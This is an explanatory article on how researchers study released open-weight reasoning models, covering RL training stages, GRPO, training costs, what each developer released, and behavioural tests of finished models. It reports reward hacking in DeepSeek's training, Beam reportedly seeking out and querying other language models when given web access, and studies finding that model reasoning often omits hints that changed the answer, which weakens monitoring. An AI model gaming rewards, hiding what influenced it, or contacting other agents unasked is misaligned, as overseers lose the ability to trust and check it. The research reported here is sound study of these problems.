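# Studying released open-weight reasoning models instead of running reinforcement learning oneself

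## How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers make such models largely with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored automatically, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most researchers outside the big laboratories cannot afford to run RL on a large model, so many study models that others have trained and released, such as DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-AI, the Qwen models from Alibaba, or Tülu and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI.

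Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code private. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. How much an outsider can learn about RL from either kind depends on how the training works, and RL is usually only the last of several stages.

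### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Every stage of training adjusts the same weights in small steps, so that some tokens become more probable and others less. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write all the stages as one formula for the direction of a step:

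$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a text of |y| tokens, and π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the next token. The gradient on the right is the change in the weights that would raise the probability of token y_t. The size of c_t scales this change, and its sign determines whether the probability is raised or lowered. The stages differ mainly in where the text comes from and in the value of c_t. The table lists both, along with the amounts of data that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports for the fully open reasoning model Olmo 3 Think.

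| Stage | Text in each step | Value of c_t | Amount in Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code | 1 for every token | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected mathematics, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning | 1 for every token | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example responses to prompts | 1 for every token of the response | About 2.3 million examples |
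| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Fixed pairs of responses | Positive for the preferred response, negative for the other | 200,000 pairs |
| RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Answers that the model has just written | Positive or negative, depending on the score | About 105,000 prompts |

Pretraining starts from random weights and takes up most of the computing time. Mid-training keeps the same objective and changes the diet. In Olmo 3 it included "thinking traces", long worked solutions, some of which the OpenAI models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had written. When Ettinger and colleagues compared an intermediate version of this data with and without the traces and some instruction data, the model's average mathematics score was 48.7 with them and 43.1 without. The result of these two stages is the base model. (Olmo 3 also has a short extra phase on long documents.)

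A base model may have been trained on a great deal of reasoning before RL begins. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges this about its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-AI did not deliberately add synthetic text, but the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to a large amount of reasoning.

SFT still gives every token of the response a weight of 1, so the signal comes entirely from the choice of examples, which teach the model to answer a prompt rather than continue it as a base model would. DPO is the first stage that also lowers probabilities. For each pair of responses, it raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one, and it pushes harder when the model currently ranks them in the wrong order. The contrast can provide information that the good response alone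 does not. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development version of Olmo directly on responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired the same kind of responses with worse ones from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B and applied DPO, the score rose to 72.9.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the recipe behind the Tülu 3 models. Earlier RL on language models usually relied on a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to predict how much people will like a response. RLVR replaces that network with a function that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem in Olmo 3, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs test cases. Olmo 3's RL stage also covers general chat, where another language model scores the response between 0 and 1, so the name RLVR doesn't strictly fit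 the whole stage. The Tülu order of SFT, DPO and RLVR is still in use, for example in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on.

All these stages change the same weights, and the final file contains no record of which stage made which change. A checkpoint can also combine several runs. For example, the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think is a weighted average of two models that Ettinger and colleagues trained with different learning rates.

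### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler version of the older PPO algorithm. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect partway through an answer. GRPO drops this network and instead compares several answers to the same question.

A step begins with sampling. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each of these is a rollout. A program then scores every rollout. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek-AI trained with RL alone, the score was the sum of an accuracy reward and a reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. From the scores comes the advantage of each answer, which measures how much better it did than its group:

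$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, ignoring the format reward, that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation; dividing by 15 instead of 16 gives +1.68 and −0.56.) Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update pushes up the probability of everything in the four correct answers, including any false steps, and pushes down the probability of everything in the other twelve.

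If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. With GRPO, the model can therefore learn only from questions on which its attempts differ in score. In mathematics, these are mostly questions it already solves some of the time. Much of the argument over whether RL adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable stems from this property.

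Two devices limit how far a step can go. They appear in the full objective, which training tries to maximise:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

The ratio ρ is the probability of an answer under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The two probabilities differ because the weights change while the model trains on a large set of answers generated earlier. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, so the weights had already changed 15 times by the last batch. The clip stops rewarding further change once ρ rises above 1+ε for a good answer or falls below 1−ε for a bad one. In the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, the clip was very loose, with ε set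 to 10. A good answer could become eleven times as probable before the clip took effect, and the lower limit of −9 had no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative.

The second device is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities are from those of a reference model. In its runs, DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty stopped holding the model close to its base early in the 10,400-step R1-Zero run.

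Other developers change the recipe, and the changes matter when someone later infers the effects of "RL" from a finished model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. In a group of 16 answers, a correct answer has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only correct one, more than twice what it would have if four were correct. Ettinger and colleagues leave out the division, which makes the two advantages 0.94 and 0.75. They also drop the KL penalty and replace groups in which all rewards are equal with other questions.

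Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer separately, so it penalizes each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. *Dr. GRPO*, a corrected version of the algorithm, addresses this bias towards longer responses, and Ettinger and colleagues avoid it by averaging over all tokens in the batch. When a model writes longer answers after RL, part of the increase may come from how the loss is averaged rather than from any benefit of thinking longer.

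### Three routes to a reasoning model

Zero-RL applies RL directly to a base model, with no SFT first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Zero-RL makes the effects of RL easiest to see because no other training stage comes after the base model, but results from one base model may not hold for others. Ettinger and colleagues ran zero-RL on two early Olmo base models with different mid-training data, and the one with too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer, more complex solutions.

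Most finished reasoning models go through SFT before RL. DeepSeek-R1 does, and Olmo 3 Think goes through both SFT and DPO. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the largest Qwen 3 models first fine-tuned them on long worked solutions, then ran RL on only 3,995 questions. Over 170 steps of RL, the AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The starting score was far above R1-Zero's, which suggests that much of a finished model's performance can be in place before RL begins.

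The third route is distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model to imitate another model's outputs. DeepSeek-AI released several small distilled models alongside DeepSeek-R1. The smaller Qwen 3 models were also distilled, using roughly a tenth of the GPU hours that RL would have needed for comparable gains. A distilled model can reason at length and be named after a famous RL model without any RL training of its own. Its behaviour may reflect what RL did to its teacher, but its weights changed through imitation, so comparing them with the base model's weights measures the effect of fine-tuning rather than RL.

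In practice the routes overlap. Most of the reasoning examples in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it was partly distilled before going through DPO and RL. DeepSeek-AI likewise used filtered and rewritten solutions from R1-Zero to prepare DeepSeek-R1 for its first round of RL. A habit that seems to come from a model's last RL stage may therefore come from earlier training on text written by another RL-trained model.

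### What a run leaves behind

The final weights are a small part of what an RL run produces. The rest includes:

- The rollouts. At 512 per step for 10,400 steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training.
- The reward for each rollout, which shows what the training actually favoured, including any answers that scored well for a bad reason.
- Within-run checkpoints, the weights at various steps between the start and the end.
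- Logs of quantities such as average reward and response length. In the final RL run of the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, with 7 billion parameters, answers first became slightly shorter and then slowly longer, a turn that the two endpoints alone would hide.
- Abandoned runs and trial settings. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. For their non-reasoning model, Olmo 3 Instruct, they picked the final RL checkpoint by average score, response length and an informal "vibe test".
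- Runs with other seeds, where anyone has paid for them. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a result is chance.

The discarded material can explain features of the released model. DeepSeek-AI used rewards from a preference model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's second RL stage, because it had found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Someone who has only the final weights can test whether the released model exploits a flawed reward, but cannot see how reward hacking developed in the training that led DeepSeek-AI to set this limit.

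The central question for research on released models is therefore which of these materials a claim about RL requires. To show that DeepSeek-R1 can solve a certain problem, a researcher needs only the final weights. To credit RL with that ability, the researcher also needs the model from just before RL, which SFT has already changed from the base model. Showing that the ability appeared suddenly requires checkpoints or logs from within the run, and showing that RL tends to produce it requires more than one run.

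## What the training costs and what each release leaves out

Few developers publish what their reinforcement learning cost. The most detailed figures are in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measures computing time and electricity for every stage of Olmo 3. It reports computing time in GPU-hours, each equal to one graphics processor working for one hour. Ettinger and colleagues price an hour on the H100, the chip used to train Olmo 3, at $2, and DeepSeek-AI assumes the same price for its H800 chips. The dollar figures below use this rate.

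### What an RL run costs

DPO and RL together took 10,046 GPU-hours (about $20,000) for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) Olmo 3 Think model and 96,561 GPU-hours (about $193,000) for the 32B model. DPO accounted for under 3% of the 7B total and under 1% of the 32B total.

Most of the GPU time in RL goes into generating answers, called rollouts. An RL system splits its GPUs between a generator, which produces the rollouts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. In the 32B run, the generator used 68,500 GPU-hours and the trainer 27,400. The generator also accounted for 87% of the energy used by DPO and RL. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a model has to generate each one token by token, so the trainer's GPUs were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new rollouts. The non-reasoning Olmo 3 Instruct of the same size needed only 7,128 GPU-hours for SFT, DPO and RL combined.

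The strongest Olmo model, Olmo 3.1 Think, cost more. Ettinger and colleagues produced it after the first release by continuing their best 32B run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to 112,896 GPU-hours, or about $226,000. Some of this may already be included in the 97,000 hours that Morrison and colleagues report. They attribute their figure to Olmo 3 Think and don't mention version 3.1, but the RL part of it, 95,900 GPU-hours, would keep 224 GPUs busy for almost 18 days. Ettinger and colleagues give about five days for the original RL runs, with at least one day lost to instability. Either the original runs used several times as many GPUs at once, or the measured total includes part of the extension. The RL behind Olmo 3.1 Think therefore took between about 113,000 and 209,000 GPU-hours.

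These figures cover final runs only. Across the whole Olmo 3 family, RL used about 1.41 million GPU-hours. Development, which included testing reward designs, generation strategies and settings as well as failed attempts, took 91% of the generator's hours and 93% of the trainer's. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final RL runs cost about $230,000 and development about $2.6 million. An outsider can avoid much of the development cost by repeating the published recipe on the same model, but probably not when using a different base model, because, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, RL theory is too undeveloped to predict good settings for a given base model.

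*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating the SFT data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total leaves out some preparatory experiments on a 30B model and the training of DeepSeek-V3, for which Ettinger and colleagues quote a cost of $5.576 million.

By October 2026 at least one open-weight developer, the startup Reflection AI, had run RL on a far larger scale. It spent four weeks on RL for its first model, Beam. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, the run used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and produced more than 100 million rollouts, compared with about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. That is roughly 7.1 million GPU-hours, 48 times DeepSeek-AI's total, and each GB300 is also much faster than an H800. At $2 an hour the run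 would have cost about $14 million, but that rate is probably too low for such a new chip. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection pays $150 million a month for GB300s and other hardware in a single data center. Reflection says that Beam's scores were still rising when the run ended.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO and RL | 10,046 | $20,000 |
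| Olmo 3 Think 32B, DPO and RL | 96,561 | $193,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extension of RL | 112,896 | $226,000 |
| All RL for the Olmo 3 family, with development | 1.41 million | $2.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with its SFT data | 46,000 | $92,000 |
| Beam, RL only | about 7.1 million | $14 million, probably more |
| Testing a finished 32B model on AIME 2024, 64 answers per problem | about 70 | $140 |

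The last row is an estimate based on the Olmo measurements. The generator used 68,500 GPU-hours to produce the roughly 18.7 billion tokens that the 32B trainer processed, or about 273,000 tokens per GPU-hour. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and DeepSeek-AI sampled 64 answers to each when it tested R1. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 19 million tokens, or about 70 GPU-hours. The estimate is probably too high, because the generator also produced answers that the training discarded. Some studies sample much more heavily, but even 1,024 answers per problem would take only about 1,100 GPU-hours, roughly 1% of the RL run.

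For the largest models, memory is a greater obstacle than time. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a standard server with eight H100s. A researcher with a single server is likely to choose one of the distilled R1 models, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. These models were trained differently from R1, which was itself not trained by RL alone.

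### How DeepSeek-AI built R1

R1-Zero came from a single stage of RL on DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1 took four further stages, and DeepSeek-AI calls the models between them Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. **A small round of SFT, the "cold start".** DeepSeek-AI gathered thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same manner, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples produced Dev1.
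2. **The first RL stage.** This used the rule-based rewards of R1-Zero, plus a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. It turned Dev1 into Dev2.
3. **A large round of SFT.** Dev2 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of reasoning prompts, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. To these it added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them taken from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning on the combined set produced Dev3.
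4. **The second RL stage.** Another 1,700 steps, on both reasoning and general prompts, turned Dev3 into R1.

According to DeepSeek-AI's list of training settings, both rounds of SFT began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so Dev3, the third-stage model, did not inherit Dev2's weights. The first RL stage influenced R1 only through the text that Dev2 generated. RL directly updated the released model's weights only in the final 1,700 steps, about a sixth of the 10,400 steps used for R1-Zero.

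The SFT before those steps used 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code, with an average length of 5,355 tokens. DeepSeek-AI trained on these roughly 4.3 billion tokens for two or three epochs. The mathematics examples averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so Dev3 had already learned by imitation to reason at length. The difference between R1 and DeepSeek-V3-Base therefore includes the effects of this SFT as well as the RL. Comparing R1 with Dev3 would isolate the last RL stage, but DeepSeek-AI published only Dev3's benchmark scores, not its weights.

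Without this information, readers can misinterpret the tone of R1's reasoning. R1 tends to think in the first person singular ("I need to..."), which they might take for a kind of self-awareness that emerged during RL. R1-Zero, which had no SFT, more often wrote "we" or avoided such pronouns. DeepSeek-AI says it chose the first-person style for the cold-start data because users find it more intuitive and engaging. It also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

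DeepSeek-AI also shaped the reasoning in some of the general examples. It had a model write out its thoughts before answering, and asked it to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone and to begin by considering who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. If R1 begins its reasoning by speculating about the user's intentions, the SFT data is an obvious source of that habit. R1 also prefers to use one language at a time, but DeepSeek-AI filtered mixed-language reasoning out of both SFT sets and rewarded consistent language in both RL stages, so researchers can't tell from the finished model which measure had the most effect.

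R1-Zero avoids nearly all of these complications, so it is usually the better choice for studying RL, even though R1 is better known and its output is more pleasant to read.

### Distilled models in the R1 and Qwen families

DeepSeek-AI made the six distilled models by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same set of about 800,000 examples, again for two or three passes, with no RL afterwards. Dev2 wrote most of the reasoning examples in the set, before R1 existed, so the distilled models did not learn from R1 as their name suggests. Their training is closest to Dev3's, and R1's last RL stage did not influence them, even indirectly.

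Their starting points also vary:

| Distilled model | Model that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

The two smallest models start from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. Some differences between R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B therefore come from Alibaba's mathematics training rather than DeepSeek's data. The largest starts from a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, rather than from a base model. A trend across the six sizes could reflect these different starting models as well as size, and a trend across the four Qwen models could reflect the switch from the mathematics versions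 to the general ones.

Alibaba released base models for the smaller, distilled models in the original Qwen3 family, but not for the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which went through RL. Ettinger and colleagues make the same point about the 32B model. Outsiders can therefore compare only the distilled Qwen3 models with their bases. For a model that went through RL, they can use the older QwQ-32B, whose base model, Qwen2.5-32B, is public, although the checkpoint from which the RL started is not.

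Researchers cannot tell from a high mathematics score whether a model has been through RL, so they have to check its documentation. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a fully open 70B model from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, whose developers put reasoning data into its earlier training and then used only simple SFT to demonstrate its potential. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version scored 78.4 on AIME 2024. Olmo 3.1 Think, which has less than half the parameters but went through weeks of RL, scored 80.6. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the value of RL.

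### What each developer released

The next table lists what an outsider can obtain for the models that most of this research uses. "Stage checkpoints" are weights from the end of an earlier training stage, such as SFT.

| Model | Base model | Stage checkpoints | Within-run RL checkpoints | Training data | Reward code | RL logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | None exist (single stage) | No | Described only | Described only | Published curves |
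| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | No | No | Described, with examples | Described only | A few curves |
| R1 distilled models | Yes, except the 70B (instruction-tuned parent) | None exist (single stage) | No RL | Described, with examples | No RL | No RL |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3, two largest | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3, smaller | Yes | No | No RL | No | No RL | No RL |
| Tülu 3 | Yes, Meta's Llama 3.1 | Yes, SFT and DPO | None listed | Post-training only | Yes | Published curves |
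| Olmo 3 Think | Yes | Yes, SFT and DPO | Yes | Yes, all stages | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Yes | None exist (single stage) | Yes | Yes, all stages | Yes | Yes |
| Beam | None announced | None announced | None announced | No | None announced | None announced |

Of the models covered here, only R1-Zero, Tülu and Olmo allow a researcher to compare the weights just before RL with those just after it. The Allen Institute released its post-training data for Tülu 3, but the models start from Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not published. If a Tülu 3 model improves at a task during RL, nobody outside Meta can check whether the pretraining data already contained examples of that task.

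Undisclosed pretraining data can invalidate an RL experiment. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which rewards unrelated to the correct answer improved a model as much as correct rewards did, and suggest that the model may have been trained on the test questions during mid-training. Partly to rule this out, they built Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a family of 7B models trained with RL directly from the Olmo 3 base model. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and one for a mixture of these. Before training, they removed any RL data that overlapped with the pretraining or mid-training data. They later added 3.1 versions for mathematics and code. Because every version starts from the same weights, researchers can also compare the effects of RL on different tasks.

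Even with Olmo, researchers need to check which training stages two models share. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct are the same size and come from the same developer, and Instruct doesn't write out long reasoning. But both go through the SFT stage on long worked solutions, as Morrison and colleagues describe, before Instruct receives its own SFT, DPO and RL. The developers kept the shared stage because it improved Instruct's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. A feature that both models have may therefore come from reasoning data, so using Instruct as a control for Think will not show what reasoning training as a whole does.

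The Olmo release has limits too. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as containing every stage, checkpoint and data point, and their list of artifacts includes the RL prompts, the training code and the logs of the main runs. The list has no separate entry for the rollouts or for the many trial runs, which used more than 90% of the RL compute. Researchers can follow the run that the developers selected, but will find it difficult to learn how typical it was. Repeating the RL stage of the 7B Think model with another seed would cost about $20,000, which some university groups could afford. Repeating it for the 32B model would cost nearly ten times as much.

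### Open-weight releases in late 2026

Reflection disclosed a lot about Beam's RL but released little of the evidence. It published the weights on October 16, 2026. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists what came with them: compressed versions of the model, a small companion model that speeds up its answers, code for fine-tuning, and tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards. All of this helps people use or adapt Beam, but the list includes no base model or checkpoints from the RL run. Turing Post also notes that the release falls short of a fully open training process.

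Reflection must have had such checkpoints. Deutscher describes a system that responded to certain data errors by returning the training run to an earlier point and continuing from there, which requires saved weights from that point. The run that led to Beam may therefore not have been one unbroken sequence of steps.

Beam's final weights come from a distillation step after the large RL run. According to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), Reflection also trained a second model from the pretrained checkpoint for safety and alignment, with its own SFT and RL. It then combined this model with the one from the large RL run by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those that the teachers would assign. Even if Reflection released the base model, comparing it with Beam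 would not isolate the effect of the large RL run, because the safety training and the distillation would also contribute to the difference.

Reflection trained Beam to avoid unnecessarily long answers, even correct ones, and users can set how much reasoning they want. The length of its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how long a model would reason if its reward depended only on correctness, as R1-Zero's largely did.

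Reflection observed that Beam's scores on web browsing rose during one phase of training, although the tasks in that phase included no browsing. Help Net Security reports that the model, when it had access to the web, also began to look for other language models and send them questions. These observations are well worth checking, because if RL on one kind of task produces new behaviour on another, that matters for understanding RL and for predicting risks. An outsider can test whether the released Beam behaves this way, but they would need checkpoints from before and after the phase to confirm when the behaviour appeared, and a list of the phase's tasks to confirm that none involved browsing.

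IFM, the institute behind K2-V2, has promised to release much more with its K2 Horizon models. MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s IFM releases six fully open AI models* describes the release as including training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The model cards, the pages from which users download the weights, describe a less complete release. For the largest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* states that the final checkpoint is available and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* has the same wording for a smaller model. IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-FP8* offers only the weights from the first stage of final training, with the final checkpoint still to come. Until IFM releases the missing files, K2 Horizon belongs with the other open-weight models. The cards do not specify whether the intermediate checkpoints will include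 any from RL. If they do, K2 Horizon could give outsiders their first inside view of RL training on a model more than ten times the size of Olmo 3 Think.

Some developers release the means to repeat the training instead of a record of it. The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes a model that Prime Intellect made by applying SFT and RL to Z.ai's base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base on up to 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Prime Intellect published the model, the complete recipe, its RL software and a wide collection of the environments, which consist of tasks and the programs that score them. A researcher can inspect those programs for flawed rewards without running any training, which is impossible for R1, Qwen3 or Beam.

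## Testing the behaviour of finished models

The cheapest way to study reinforcement learning is to give a finished model tasks and record what it does. Much of the early research on DeepSeek-R1 did this. It produced detailed descriptions of how reasoning models behave, but much less evidence about which stage of training caused that behaviour.

### What open weights make possible

Researchers can send prompts to a closed model too, but its developer decides what they see. OpenAI, for example, kept the reasoning of its o1 model private. A model's reasoning can contain important information that its final answer leaves out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Words referring to the hint appeared in 93% of the model's reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

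Anyone with a model's weights can see the probability it assigns to every token and fully control how it generates text. They can forbid certain tokens, or stop the model partway through its reasoning, change a sentence, and have it continue a hundred times from that point. The weights file stays the same, so other groups can later repeat the test on an identical model.

Studies of R1 often give up this last advantage. Most groups can't run the full model, so they pay to use a copy that a company hosts. Young reached every model through such a service and warns that hosts may compress the weights or add their own instructions.

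### The structure and length of R1's reasoning

The broadest early study is *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read R1's output, drew up a list of reasoning stages, had GPT-4o label 400 reasoning texts from four kinds of task, and checked the labels by hand. R1 usually restates the problem, then breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders that answer, often several times, before settling on a final one. In some of the later rounds R1 tries a new approach, but in many it goes back over an assumption it has already checked, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

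They also tested whether longer reasoning gives better answers. R1 answered each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 fifty times, and they sorted the answers to each problem into five groups by reasoning length. Accuracy rose with length, then peaked and fell. Multiplication showed the same pattern for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. However long it reasoned, R1 always succeeded with up to 6 digits and almost always failed with more than 12.

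This does not establish that R1 would do better if it stopped sooner, because the experiment sorted answers by length after R1 had written them. A long answer may be one that had already gone wrong, and Marjanović and colleagues suggest that R1 sometimes continues with a bad approach until it gives up. A second experiment is more informative because it controlled the length directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average when its reasoning was not cut off. Cutting the reasoning off early and asking for an answer nearly halved the output with little loss of accuracy.

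Marjanović and colleagues later repeated parts of the study on two newer models, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and gpt-oss-120b. On AIME 2024, both models' accuracy peaked at a certain reasoning length, as R1's did. Qwen3's reasoning also went through the same stages as R1's, but gpt-oss wrote much shorter reasoning without the repeated rounds of reconsideration. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with RL as well, so RL does not always produce those rounds.

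### Whether models mention the hints they use

If a model's reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer, people who monitor the reasoning will miss it. Researchers usually test for this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 and found, as Young reports, that R1's reasoning mentioned the hint in 39% of such cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 25%.

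Young extended the test to 12 models, including Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share of any model, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The share also varied with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% when the hint was supposedly the model's own earlier answer, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer key obtained without permission.

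R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young gives three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the language model that judged the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge clearly matters. Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models, and the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The paper describes the ranking of models as stable across the two methods, but some of its own figures contradict this:

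| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |

The larger Olmo model acknowledges hints more often under one method, and the smaller one does under the other. The test is therefore poor evidence for the exact rate in any one model or for small differences between models. It is still good evidence that these models often leave out what influenced them, and that they leave out some hints more often than others.

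### Resampling the reasoning

Reading a reasoning text shows what the model wrote but not which parts affected the answer. With open weights, researchers can test this by cutting the text at a given sentence and letting the model write the rest again many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence S in four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning just before S and let the model continue 100 times.
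2. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence T differs in meaning from S.
3. Cut the reasoning just after S and again let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets, using KL divergence.

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ in place of } S)\ \|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

One test problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, not 0110. The model's chance of answering correctly falls steadily until the thirteenth sentence of its reasoning, where it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and then rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses this turning point because the model has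 not yet done the calculation.

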